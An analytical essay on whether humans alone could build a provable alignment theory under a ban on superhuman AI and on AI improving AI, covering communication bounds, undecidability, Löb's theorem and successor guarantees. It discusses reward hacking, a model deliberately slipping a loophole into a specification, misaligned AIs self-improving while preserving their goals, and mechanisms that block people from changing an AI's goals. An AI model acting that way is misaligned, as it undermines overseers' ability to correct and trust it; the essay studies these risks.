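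The example has all four parts in some form, and humans found it, which is modest evidence that humans can prove relevant theorems. But its guarantee is far too weak to justify building a superhuman system.

### Limits on what a theory can specify

Corrigibility is a small target. Nayebi argues separately that any workable target must be small, because agreeing on a large one requires too much communication.

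*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models alignment as a conversation between N agents, some human and some AI, about M tasks. Each task has at least D possible states and an objective that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs, a distance ν apart, and exchange messages. They agree on a task when, with probability above 1 − δ, the scores any two of them expect differ by at most ε.

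Nayebi then asks how much they must communicate in the worst case. The symbol Ω means "at least proportional to".

| Conditions | Cost of agreement in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Any method of communication, with unlimited computing power | Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits |
| Methods that leave the agents' beliefs less than half as far apart as at the start | Ω(MN²(ν + log(1/ε))) bits |
| Methods in which each bit shifts the evidence by a limited factor and the agents first construct shared starting beliefs | Ω(MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))) bits |
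| Agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling and disagree about an extremely rare state | time that grows at least as fast as M·e^D |

The general bound grows in proportion to the number of objectives, which is not necessarily a problem. For a million objectives, one human, one AI and a tolerance of ε = 0.01, the formula gives roughly 27 million bits, or a little over three megabytes, times an unknown constant. The bound becomes prohibitively large only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for instance if people want something different in every possible state of the world.

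The bounds that contain D are more troubling. A situation with only 100 yes-or-no features has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, and no conversation could cover them one by one. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which an AI scores well in a way nobody wanted, is inevitable somewhere in a large space of situations. Nayebi recommends concentrating on the situations where errors would be most dangerous and aligning AI with a short list of objectives.

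These are worst-case results. Each proves that some objectives and starting beliefs are this expensive, not that human values are among them. If what people want follows patterns, agents may be able to agree on the patterns without going through every state. Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible, with a number of messages proportional at most to

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

and describes alignment as tractable in principle if designers limit the objectives and exploit the structure of the task.

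Agreement in this sense is not enough for alignment, though. Two agents can expect the same score from an action while only one of them cares about the score. A theory would still have to explain why the AI acts on the objective it has come to understand.

The bounds constrain AI researchers as much as human ones. Nayebi derives the general bound for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, so a superhuman alignment researcher could not get around it. If these results count against a theory-first route, they count equally against an AI-assisted exit that aims at the same target.

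### Undecidability and how to avoid it

A more sweeping objection is that proving an AI safe is mathematically impossible. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain which part of this is true. They assume we already have a judge, a function that takes an AI's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They then ask whether a verifier could take any AI's code and always decide correctly whether that AI's outputs satisfy the judge on every input.

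No verifier can correctly classify every possible AI as aligned or misaligned. Suppose one could. A programmer could then write an AI that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the AI's own code. The AI produces an unacceptable output if the verifier classifies it as aligned, and only acceptable outputs if the verifier classifies it as misaligned, so the verifier is wrong either way. Rice's theorem generalizes this result to any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute.

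Nayebi likewise proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi adds that existing methods of using AI to help oversee other AI, such as debate between two systems, cannot certify this in every case either.

Both results rule out only a test that works for every program. Melo and colleagues propose starting from a finite set of components that people have proved to have the desired property, and combining them only by operations that preserve it. Designers could build infinitely many different systems this way, all aligned by construction, and would not need to run the many other programs whose alignment remains undecidable.

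An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed amount of computation, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and in principle someone could use the judge to check the network's output for each one. In practice this would take far too long for any interesting network. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with a harmless one that the judge accepts. The combined system is certain to satisfy the judge, but it is somewhat slower and less useful.

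The guarantee no longer holds if the network runs in a loop, as it does when people turn a language model into an agent. The loop may never end, and a judge that checks outputs one at a time does not assess their combined effect. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee with a mechanism that forces the agent to halt after a limited number of steps. They acknowledge that halting only makes an AI's alignment decidable and does not make the AI aligned. Most of the difficulty also shifts to building the filter's judge, which must already capture what people want.

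Undecidability therefore leaves open whether a solution exists. It does mean that researchers must choose which kind of system to prove things about, instead of trying to certify whatever a company has trained. In the 2025 paper, Nayebi considered such a restriction unlikely because people would not limit the kinds of agents they build. That forecast is reasonable for an open market, but under a ban on superhuman AI, governments could refuse to permit any design that lacked a proof, which would give designers a strong reason to build provable systems.

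Nayebi prefers to check safety over a limited number of steps, and presents a result that such checks can be quick and can hide the AI's internal details from the inspector. In this result, an agent counts as safe only if it has exactly zero chance of a violation within those steps. An inspector who samples the agent's behaviour can find failures that happen fairly often, but would almost certainly miss one that happens once in 2¹⁰⁰ runs. Nayebi's own bound on rare states quantifies this difficulty. One rare failure of a superhuman system could be disastrous, so short checks can support a guarantee of safety but can't replace it.

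### The state of the theory programmes

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is the closest to a full theory-first route. It aims at a general theory of agents that learn with limited computing power. In a funding request titled *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy writes that researchers could use the theory to analyse the threats from unaligned agents rigorously and to prove that an alignment method works under clear assumptions.

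One candidate method is Physicalist Superimitation, which Kosoy describes in *AI Alignment Metastrategy* as much more detailed than the general idea of having an AI learn human values, but still not detailed enough to implement. Of the four parts, the programme is still developing its account of the agent, and its design for the specification is incomplete.

Kosoy's funding request was to hire a third researcher for her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, and the page shows that the project raised no money. Other donors may support the group, but a research programme this small has hardly tested what human mathematicians could achieve.

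Two other programmes concentrate on different parts of the problem. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in California, looks for formal explanations of why a trained neural network behaves as it does. Its researchers hope that such explanations would help to detect when a network produces a good result for an unusual and possibly dangerous reason. This work would help connect a theory to real systems. The "guaranteed safe AI" approach, which David Dalrymple and others set out in 2024, is a general plan that combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. Its hardest requirement is probably a model accurate enough for the proof to apply to the real world.

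No programme has a sufficient theory, but so few people have worked on the problem that this is only weak evidence that it is too hard for humans. Failure would suggest that more strongly if thousands of people had tried for decades. The lack of a theory is stronger evidence that one will not be finished soon, because a ban would not fill the empty research posts unless governments also paid for the work.

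### The objection that mathematics cannot reach far enough

The commenter on Kosoy's work who preferred machine learning and psychology also argued that there is no evidence for the mathematical approach, only loose intuitions and preferences. The commenter pointed out that the fields engineers would draw on all use mathematics, but few rely on precise formulations that allow proofs. Another reader asked whether these fields were too immature to produce friendly AI or whether their current level of rigour was enough. The commenter agreed that the practice of other fields could not settle the matter.

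The objection combines two gaps, one of which is between formal agents and human values. Nobody has defined what people want in a form that mathematicians could put into a theorem, and people disagree and change their minds. Corrigibility avoids some of this difficulty, since "shut down when asked" is much easier to formalise than "do what is good". But Nayebi's agent still needs a measure of irreversible effects, and someone must choose which effects count. It also needs humans who know when to shut it down.

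The other gap lies between formal agents and trained neural networks. A theorem might concern an agent with explicit beliefs and utilities, but engineers get a network with billions of unlabeled parameters. The commenter doubted that systems built on logic or probability would be any easier to interpret or prove safe. The gap is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify the networks companies already have. A theory-first route can avoid part of it by designing a new system to fit the theory, but the whole gap remains if the only practical way to build a superhuman system is to train a large network.

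Kosoy replied that a competent civilisation would at least try to create such a theory before anything else. This is a reason to try, but it doesn't make success more likely. The commenter also questioned whether a competent civilisation would be this patient, since it would have to care a great deal about the distant future. Kosoy's reply still seems reasonable if a ban is already in place, because the main downsides of trying are then salaries and delay.

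Kosoy makes a better argument for theory, which is that people need an independent reason to trust interpretability tools. She thinks that reason would have to come from a theoretical foundation or some other reliable measurement, and nobody has either. On this view, critics of the theory-first route will need some theory too. The remaining disagreement is about how much theory is needed and whether it must include a proof.

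### What "theory alone" excludes

A theory-first route relies on humans to develop the theory, but mathematicians use computers. How much help from machines is compatible with the argument for a permanent ban?

The clearest case is a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. It doesn't invent anything, and people can keep it small enough to inspect. Undecidability doesn't prevent it from working, because checking a given proof is mechanical even where no program can decide in general whether a proof exists. A proof checker would help humans know that they had succeeded, and it isn't the kind of system a ban on AI improving AI concerns.

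A checker would help only with the logic, however. If Nayebi's theorem about many rounds is correct, a checker would accept it without warning that it covers only agents that hardly care about the next round. People would still have to judge whether the theorem's definitions and assumptions describe the machine they want to build.

A harder case is the use of a frozen model, an existing AI system that nobody trains further, as a mathematical assistant. At one extreme, the help is trivial. Nayebi reports using GPT-5 to reword parts of the revised corrigibility paper, and nobody would say this made the theorems the work of AI. At the other extreme, a model might propose the central definitions and write most of the proofs.

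Even a frozen model could break a ban on AI improving AI. A theorem about how agents learn may also help someone build a more capable agent. Kosoy wants researchers to order the theoretical problems so that results with direct applications to capabilities come as late as possible, which suggests that some such results are unavoidable. ControlAI's draft UK law counts the design of reward mechanisms as AI research, so it could cover an AI that devised something like Nayebi's five utilities largely on its own.

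A regime could exempt frozen models that work on approved problems, with humans choosing the definitions. The exemption could be permanent because it would not depend on building anything new. For the five-step argument, whether existing models are enough matters more than whether a human or a machine had a particular idea, because if existing models are enough, the rule against using AI to build better AI can stay in force forever.

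Suppose finding the theorems requires a model more capable than any that existed when the ban began. If humans built it without AI labour, they would comply with the ban on AI improving AI, but they might violate a research restriction and, if the model were good enough at everything else, the ban on superhuman AI. If they could not build it without AI labour, this route would require lifting the ban on AI improving AI.

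This plan would no longer be a theory-first route in the sense used here, even if it produced a proof, because the model would be doing original alignment research and people would have to decide whether to trust it. A proof checker would help, since it would reject a false proof whoever wrote it. But the model could also, by mistake or on purpose, choose a specification with a loophole, or an assumption that no real machine satisfies.

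To catch this, humans would have to understand what the theorem states, what it assumes and how the assumptions relate to the machine, but they would not have to follow every step of a long proof. They may be able to do this even when the proof is thousands of pages long, provided the definitions are few and clear. But if humans cannunderstand the definitions, then nobody knows that the theory is right, and officials asked to lift the ban on superhuman AI would have to rely entirely on the model's output.

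## Which restrictions could stay after humans build an aligned superhuman system

Only the ban on AI improving AI could stay as it is once humans use the theory to build an aligned superhuman system. The ban on superhuman AI needs at least an exception for designs with an accepted proof, and any restriction on research has to allow the engineering as well as the theory.

This assumes that humans can build the system while the ban is in force, which depends on what counts as AI improving AI.

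### What the builders could do under the ban

A strict definition might forbid any use of a trained model to make an AI system more capable, which is close to the condition in *A Narrow Path*. A loose definition might forbid such use only if no person has approved the aims, designs and methods before each stage, as in ControlAI's draft UK law. The table applies both definitions to seven cases.

| Activity | Strict definition | Loose definition | Cost of the strict definition |
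|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on data that people made | Allows it | Allows it | None |
| Automated architecture search | Allows it only if no trained model proposes the designs | Allows it if a person approves each stage | Some efficiency |
| A coding assistant | Forbids it for code that improves AI | Allows it for plans that a person approved | Much more programming time |
| Training data written by a model | Forbids it | Allows it if a person approves the method | Possibly a shortage of data |
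| A design that AI proposes and a human approves | Forbids it | Allows it | Ideas that humans would have missed |
| Joint research by humans and AI | Forbids it | Allows it while humans approve each stage | A large research workforce |
| A system that keeps learning after release | Forbids it | Allows it if humans fixed the learning method | A less adaptable system, which humans must keep updating |

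Nearly all modern AI is trained by gradient descent. A program compares a network's output with the desired output, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) counts this as the classic form of self-improvement because the model updates its own parameters. This definition is too broad for a ban, because humans wrote the program that makes the changes and the network does not control them. A law against gradient descent would end machine learning as now practised, and builders would probably have to write a superhuman system by hand.

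The difficulties start when a trained model supplies part of the training. Developers often have one model grade another's answers, which Weston and Foerster describe as standard for the most advanced models. A strict definition of AI improving AI would forbid this. It would also forbid much of reinforcement learning, in which a partly trained model attempts problems and learns from its successes, because the model produces its own training material. Lawmakers could exempt training in which humans set the problems and an ordinary program checks the answers. Without that exemption, developers would lose one of their most productive methods.

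An architecture search tests many network designs and keeps the best. Humans can write the search as an ordinary program. In systems like Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model writes the variations instead. A loose definition would allow this if approving the whole search counts as approving a stage. If a person had to approve every variation, the search would be too slow to be worth running.

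Training data could be a bigger problem for the builders. Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja (2024), in *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement*, discuss the worry that developers may run out of text for training larger models. Existing models could write more, but Salib points out that a model could then be necessary for building its successor without being any good at computer science. A strict definition of AI improving AI would forbid this, and the builders would also have to filter out the large amount of machine-written text already on the internet. They could still use data from ordinary programs, which can generate any number of mathematical exercises.

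The coding assistant mainly saves time. In the same interview, Salib judged that GPT-4 could not yet do the most valuable parts of AI research, such as inventing new architectures. Humans had therefore built the models of that period with little help from AI in the research. This is good evidence that humans could build fairly powerful AI under a strict ban, but it doesn't show that they could build a superhuman system the same way.

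When AI proposes a design and a human approves it, how much the human contributes depends on what they understand. An engineer who approves a hundred designs a day because they score well on tests contributes little. That engineer would contribute more if each design came with a proof from a theory the engineer understood.

Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, go much further and propose that developers build AI specifically to do AI research with people. Humans and AI would work together to choose problems, create benchmarks, invent methods, design and run experiments, and analyse the errors. Weston and Foerster argue that this "co-improvement" would be faster than trying to automate research completely, because humans and AI are currently good at different things, and safer, because people could steer at every step. They also hope it could lead to systems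 with superhuman ability in machine learning theory, and so to provably safe AI.

This position paper offers no experiment comparing co-improvement with full automation. Weston and Foerster also expect AI to take over more of the work as it improves, and a successful project to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. A loose ban would let the human share of the work shrink as long as somebody kept approving the stages. The proof that Weston and Foerster hope for would then come from the kind of AI labour that a theory-first route doesn't use.

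The last case matters most for the theory because Kosoy's programme studies agents that learn, so a strict definition could outlaw the kind of system it describes. An exemption could let a system learn about the world by a method that humans have fixed, but forbid it from changing that method or training other systems. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, suggests a similar division for research. The learning algorithm would have a "fixed meta level", but what it learns could still become very powerful. The commenter thinks this might make it easier to prove that the AI has desirable properties.

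A strict ban that exempts ordinary reinforcement learning and learning by a fixed method would slow the project but doesn't seem to make it impossible. A loose ban would make the project easier but prevent less. If humans could build the system only under a loose ban, the loose ban is the one that could stay, and that ban would let AI do most of the research.

### A guarantee for one system or for all its successors

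Once the system exists, the purpose of the ban depends on what the builders have proved. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) distinguishes verifying a fixed system from determining whether a guarantee persists when the system modifies itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (October 2026), a survey, similarly warns that people must recheck old guarantees after a system changes how it improves itself.

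A permanent ban on AI improving AI makes good sense if the builders have a guarantee only for a fixed system. The proof then assumes that the system does not rewrite itself. If people let it do so, the proof would remain valid, but it would no longer apply to the system they were running. Nor would it cover any new AI the system built. The ban keeps the assumption true and prevents the system from creating successors that nobody has proved anything about.

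A ban on AI improving AI would have to bind the superhuman system as well as the people who use it. The threat of prison wouldn't constrain the system, so its builders would have to design it to obey the ban and prove that it does. They would also have to decide what the ban covers, because a superhuman system could advance AI without training anything, for example by explaining a better algorithm to a human researcher. A ban on such explanations would require the system to withhold a good deal of mathematics and computer science, but if they were allowed, humans might soon be building AI that they couldn't have designed themselves.

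A guarantee for successors would work by induction. The builders would prove that the first system has some safety property, and that any system with the property creates only successors that also have it. Every later generation would then be safe.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers using such a mechanism to reassure other countries that American AI will not help trample on them. Each system would refuse to help build its successor unless the successor included the same guarantee. The paper is cautious about the idea because developers already struggle to steer one system's behaviour, and keeping it steady across many generations would presumably be harder. The mechanism would also suppress people's ability to change an AI's goals, which many researchers regard as a basic safeguard against accidents. People could also use the same method to lock in bad principles.

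If the builders did prove a successor guarantee and the proof's assumptions held, banning the certified system from improving AI would no longer make anyone safer. Other systems would still be dangerous, so lawmakers could keep a rule that forbids AI from improving AI unless someone has proved that the AI involved will produce only safe successors. This licence rule could stay in law for ever, but it would not be a permanent ban in the sense of the five-step argument, because it would stop applying to any AI with such a proof.

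A modest theory therefore gives a better argument for a permanent ban than a complete theory, and it currently looks much easier to achieve.

### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) examines why a successor guarantee is hard to get. It models an agent that approves the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most direct way of formalising this runs into a theorem about the limits of proof.

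Let S be a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic. People who trust S believe that whatever it proves is true, so for any statement A they accept that if S proves A, then A is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that S can prove this implication only when it can prove A itself.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. Gödel's methods let us construct L so that S proves L equivalent to Prov(L) → A, which means "if S proves L, then A". Now suppose that S proves Prov(A) → A.

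1. By the construction of L, S proves L → (Prov(L) → A).
2. S can verify that it has this proof, and can therefore prove Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → A).
3. If S proves an implication and its first half, it also proves the second half. S knows this about itself, so step 2 gives Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(A)).
4. Checking a proof is mechanical, so S also proves Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)).
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give Prov(L) → Prov(A).
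6. With the supposition that Prov(A) → A, this becomes Prov(L) → A.
7. But Prov(L) → A is equivalent to L, so S has proved L.
8. S can verify that too, which gives Prov(L), and step 6 then gives A.

If A is the false statement 0 = 1, the theorem implies that S cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Suppose an agent M acts only if S proves the action is safe. M considers building a cleverer successor M′ that follows the same rule and reasons in the same system. M knows that if M′ takes an action b, then S proves that b is safe. To approve M′, M must infer from "S proves that b is safe" that b is safe. By Löb's theorem, S allows this inference only if M can already prove that b is safe. But M would build a cleverer successor to find good actions M has not thought of, so M cannot approve one that reasons exactly as M does.

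M could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, if S can prove that system sound. That successor could approve only successors that reason in still weaker systems, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) illustrates the problem with a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems. The assistant reports that it has proved a statement that the machine is allowed to act on. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within S, but it can't act on the report. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

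A remedy that lets the machine act on "S proves A" whenever it may act on A works for the assistant's report, but Weaver shows that it fails for some general statements. Let A(n) be the statement that the number n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in S. If A(n) is true, S can confirm it by a finite calculation. If n does encode such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). So S proves A(n) for each n, and S can prove that it does. If S could then conclude that A(n) holds for every n, it would have proved its own consistency, which is impossible. The claim that a successor is safe is also a general statement, since it covers everything the successor might do.

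Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about its successors from inside its own formal system, S. It does not make those successors dangerous, and humans can reason outside S. Mathematicians who believe that S is sound can use a stronger system that includes this belief, and there they can prove that a machine which acts only on proofs of safety in S will act safely. If humans approved every new machine this way, each generation could use S instead of a weaker system.

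A licence rule could therefore work without a guarantee that covers all successors. Each new system would need its own proof, and humans would have to check the proof's definitions and assumptions before anyone built the system. AI could then improve only as fast as people could check them, which gives up much of the speed that makes AI research by AI attractive.

### Partial solutions since 2013

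Weaver proposes adding a notion of "assertible" statements, those with a perfect rational justification. His rules allow inferring "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse, which would bring back the paradoxes. The enlarged system can prove that all of its own theorems are assertible. If the original system S is sound, the enlarged one never proves a false arithmetical statement or proves that such a statement is assertible. A designer could therefore let a machine act on statements it has shown to be assertible, but would still need separate grounds for believing that S is sound.

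*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the problem also arises outside AI. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents, become inconsistent once agents can form self-referring sentences. The paper offers two replacements that avoid this.

Researchers have also tried to do without proof altogether. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, but he did not prove that such agents would trust their successors. Demski recounts in *Seeking Collaborators* that probability theory also lacked good tools for self-reference until MIRI's work on "reflective oracles" provided some.

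Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use probabilities to prove some basic results. Their agents maximise expected utility and follow versions of updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to act on the policy that looked best before it made its observations. One theorem compares an action m that modifies the agent with the actions a that leave it as it is. If π(o) is what the agent does after observing o, and u is its utility, then

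E(u | π(o) = m) ≤ max over a of E(u | π(o) = a)

The agent never expects to do better by modifying itself than by taking its best ordinary action, so it has no reason to modify itself, though it may be indifferent between the two.

The theorem assumes that the agent's initial beliefs are coherent and that it is logically omniscient, meaning it knows every logical consequence of what it believes, which no real machine does. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned follow-up, tries to weaken the omniscience assumption. It shows that if one of the conditions fails by ε, the agent can gain at most ε by modifying itself, and that for a certain kind of learning agent the error shrinks to zero on average over time.

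This still requires the agent's probable choices in different situations to be independent. The follow-up can drop that condition by accepting weaker optimality or by requiring the agent to explore its environment. Requiring exploration would be worrying in a superhuman system, because exploring means trying things whose effects the system does not yet know. Also, even if the error vanishes on average, the agent could still make a disastrous modification early on.

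Demski says in *Seeking Collaborators* that he has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, because the probabilistic results look strong enough and their solutions seem less suspicious. But progress is slow. In *Coherent Care*, he writes that he has many ideas for his next theorem but struggles to narrow them down to an achievable step. MATS's *Abram Demski*, which describes projects he supervises for that research training programme, includes one that is closer to a regulator's problem. The project models human progress and AI progress as two reasoners that gradually improve their beliefs about mathematics and the world, and studies when one should trust the other.

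Even an agent with no wish to change may change for the worse if it makes mistakes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) compares three idealised agents. The first judges the future by its future goals, so it has reason to adopt goals that are easy to satisfy. The second ignores the effects of self-modification, so it may modify itself in any way. The third foresees these effects and judges them by its present goals, and only this agent avoids harmful changes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek et al., 2020) shows that this result depends on perfect rationality. If an initially aligned agent has limited rationality, small errors can compound until its performance collapses and it is no longer aligned.

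A weaker kind of certificate may be more practical. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its utility. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with statistical evidence of improvement and limits the risk of error over the whole sequence of changes. The overall limit is important because, if each change had an independent 1 per cent chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 changes would be about 63 per cent.

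Wu and colleagues tested the method in numerical and synthetic experiments and say its guarantees are weaker than a proof. The certificate also covers improvement on a chosen measure, and a system can improve on that measure while becoming less safe. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* reports experimental evidence that such measures can lose their validity as systems evolve, and that alignment can shift over a limited number of updates. The survey leaves open whether requirements on AI based on language models can persist over longer sequences of updates.

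A successor guarantee may still be possible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* lets a system change itself by any computable rule, but designers could restrict a system to a few kinds of change. However, the existing theorems concern idealised agents, and none would justify letting a real superhuman system design its own successors.

### Would an AI avoid improving itself?

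If an AI can't be sure its successor would be aligned either, it might follow the ban for its own reasons. This is the core of Salib's argument that AI systems will mostly not want to improve themselves.

He imagines an AI that developers reward for making paper clips. It comes to value bending metal, because that is how it earns its rewards. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the developers' standard, but it is also a powerful rival to the first AI and will take the metal for a purpose the first AI does not share.

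Copying the reward function does not help, because the first AI's real goals are spread across billions of parameters, which it may be no better than humans at interpreting. Exact copies may not be safe either, since an AI that values bent metal only if it does the bending would create competitors by copying itself.

Salib expects AI to become able to recognise this danger first, then to improve AI, and last to align the improved version, because each is harder than the one before. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI of roughly human ability would then hold off on improving AI until it had solved alignment, which would give humans time to solve it first. If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, he adds, humans would probably solve it soon, because they can already improve AI.

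The main objection is that an AI needs to align improved versions of itself only with its own goals. If its goal were to produce bent metal, for example, and it could reliably pass that goal on, it could improve itself without risking the goal, and humans would be no safer. Salib accepts that this could happen if humans push AI to superhuman levels before they have solved alignment. Some improvements, such as running on faster hardware, may also carry little risk for the AI, although he thinks a large increase in speed might change its goals too.

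This objection creates a problem for research on successor guarantees. The theorem by Demski and colleagues works for any utility function, good or bad, so a complete and practical version would help a misaligned AI trust its successors as much as it would help an aligned one. If researchers published it before anyone had solved alignment to human goals, they could remove the reason for caution that Salib relies on. A fixed-system guarantee carries less of this risk, which is another reason to work on it first.

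Salib's argument is more reassuring about a system that humans have already aligned. Such a system would have good reason not to build successors without a guarantee that they would also do what people intend. That would make the ban easier to build into its design. But its owners might still order it to improve AI, or use a simpler model that doesn't recognise the danger, so the argument can't replace the ban.

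### Reasons other than safety

Even with a successor guarantee, people might want to keep the ban, partly to control the pace of change. A chain of certified systems could transform an economy faster than courts, schools and legislatures could adapt, even if every system did exactly what its owner intended. The ban would keep progress in AI at a speed that human researchers can manage. It would be a rather crude way to slow change, because the existing superhuman system could still produce new medicines and weapons very quickly.

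Another reason to keep the ban is the distribution of power. An aligned system may be aligned only with its designers. A company or government that could use such a system to build ever better successors might gain a lead that nobody else could close, and proof that the system was aligned with its designers would worry rivals more. The ban would limit that lead, though the owner of the first system would still have an advantage.

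People may also simply want to remain involved. Weston and Foerster imagine a world in which humans are always a necessary part of decision-making, with AI extending their abilities. A permanent loose ban would legally require that human role in AI research. It would also let people change their AI systems' goals, which the mechanism in *Demonstrating Restraint* is designed to make difficult.

These reasons have to outweigh what people would give up. If certified successors could cure diseases that the first system couldn't, the ban would lead to deaths without improving safety. Governments could slow change in other ways, such as waiting periods between generations of AI or limits on how many systems anyone may run. They could share power more evenly by putting the most capable systems under joint control.

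These reasons support keeping some limits on AI improving AI, but they don't show that a complete ban would be the best limit. They apply whether humans or machines solved alignment, so a country that cared enough about the pace of change could keep the ban even if AI had done all the alignment research.

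## How long a ban can hold before and after the theory is finished

None of these reasons helps if governments cannot maintain the ban, and some of a ban's strongest supporters doubt that anyone could maintain one forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the book's website, argues that the monitoring behind such a halt would eventually fail, because nobody can stop AI research completely, so somebody would probably find a much cheaper way to build AI, or a rogue actor would get round the ban.

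We can't tell from the argument how soon this would happen. A ban with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, but at 5 per cent a year the chance is below 1 per cent. A ban that lasted a century would be permanent enough for many purposes.

The website also argues that monitoring should not last forever. Holding humanity at its present level of ability would probably take draconian control of what people think and do. Even if it didn't, the website argues that it would be a poor choice, because our descendants should be free to become what they wish and to explore the stars. It therefore presents a halt as a way to gain time and raises the question of how people should use that time.

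### Human intelligence augmentation

The website's preferred answer is to wait for biotechnology that makes some people much more intelligent, and then leave the problem to them. Scientists normally learn by trial and error, but with superhuman AI they may have to succeed on the first try. The plan calls for researchers with such good judgement that they would never expect an engineering project to finish on time and within budget unless it would. The website says the biotechnology is starting to become available and poses no serious risk to the world.

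Kosoy explains in *AI Alignment Metastrategy* why she considers augmentation harder than alignment. She isn't sure anyone has a serious plan for substantially augmenting adults, and she thinks genetic methods that act before birth look more feasible but too slow. She compares the brain to a huge, undocumented mess of computer code. A change that greatly raised intelligence might also alter a person's values, and augmented people would have a reason to hide that their values had changed. She also thinks legalising the necessary experiments under time pressure would be hard.

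Her objections about speed and law are weaker if a ban holds. A child needs roughly 25 years to become a researcher, which is too long in an open race but feasible under a ban that lasts two generations. Her objection about values still applies. One reader of her essay feared that people far cleverer than the police could commit crimes with impunity, but after some discussion agreed that slow or limited augmentation would carry little danger if it didn't change people's values. But limited augmentation may not produce the judgement hoped for on the website.

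Kosoy grants that this research, unlike most alignment work at AI companies, doesn't make AI more capable. She suggests people might pursue it alongside the mathematical theory. The two plans could help each other, since augmented mathematicians might finish the theory sooner.

### How better methods wear down a limit on training

The limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues show how a way to build AI with less computation would undermine a ban. The treaty prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²², and allows anyone to carry out smaller ones. The upper limit is slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

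Owners must also declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An undeclared cluster of 16 chips can reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations in about a week, but needs about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that needed 10²⁴ operations needs only 10²² after 2/log₁₀(g) years. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3, which gives about 4.2 years, while a factor of 6 gives about 2.6 years. After that, an undeclared cluster could do in a week what originally required a run at the legal limit. Someone willing to run the same cluster secretly for a year could start much earlier, once efficiency had doubled, because the cluster performs about 5 × 10²³ operations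 in a year.

The treaty's technical body could respond by lowering the thresholds, but then inspectors would have to track smaller clusters. At a threefold improvement each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite hard to find. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

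For this reason the treaty restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, alone cut the required computing power by a factor of about 7, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computing power that limits on training would hardly affect it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) concludes that governments would probably need some limits on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Barnett helped draft the treaty, so this opinion is not independent, but the arithmetic supports it.

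A ban on AI improving AI would not solve this problem by itself. Humans did nearly all the research behind the historical gains, and the ban would let them continue. If their work made it possible to train a competent AI researcher on a few chips, inspectors would have little hope of finding everyone who used one to improve AI. Running such a system takes even fewer chips than training it. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a handful.

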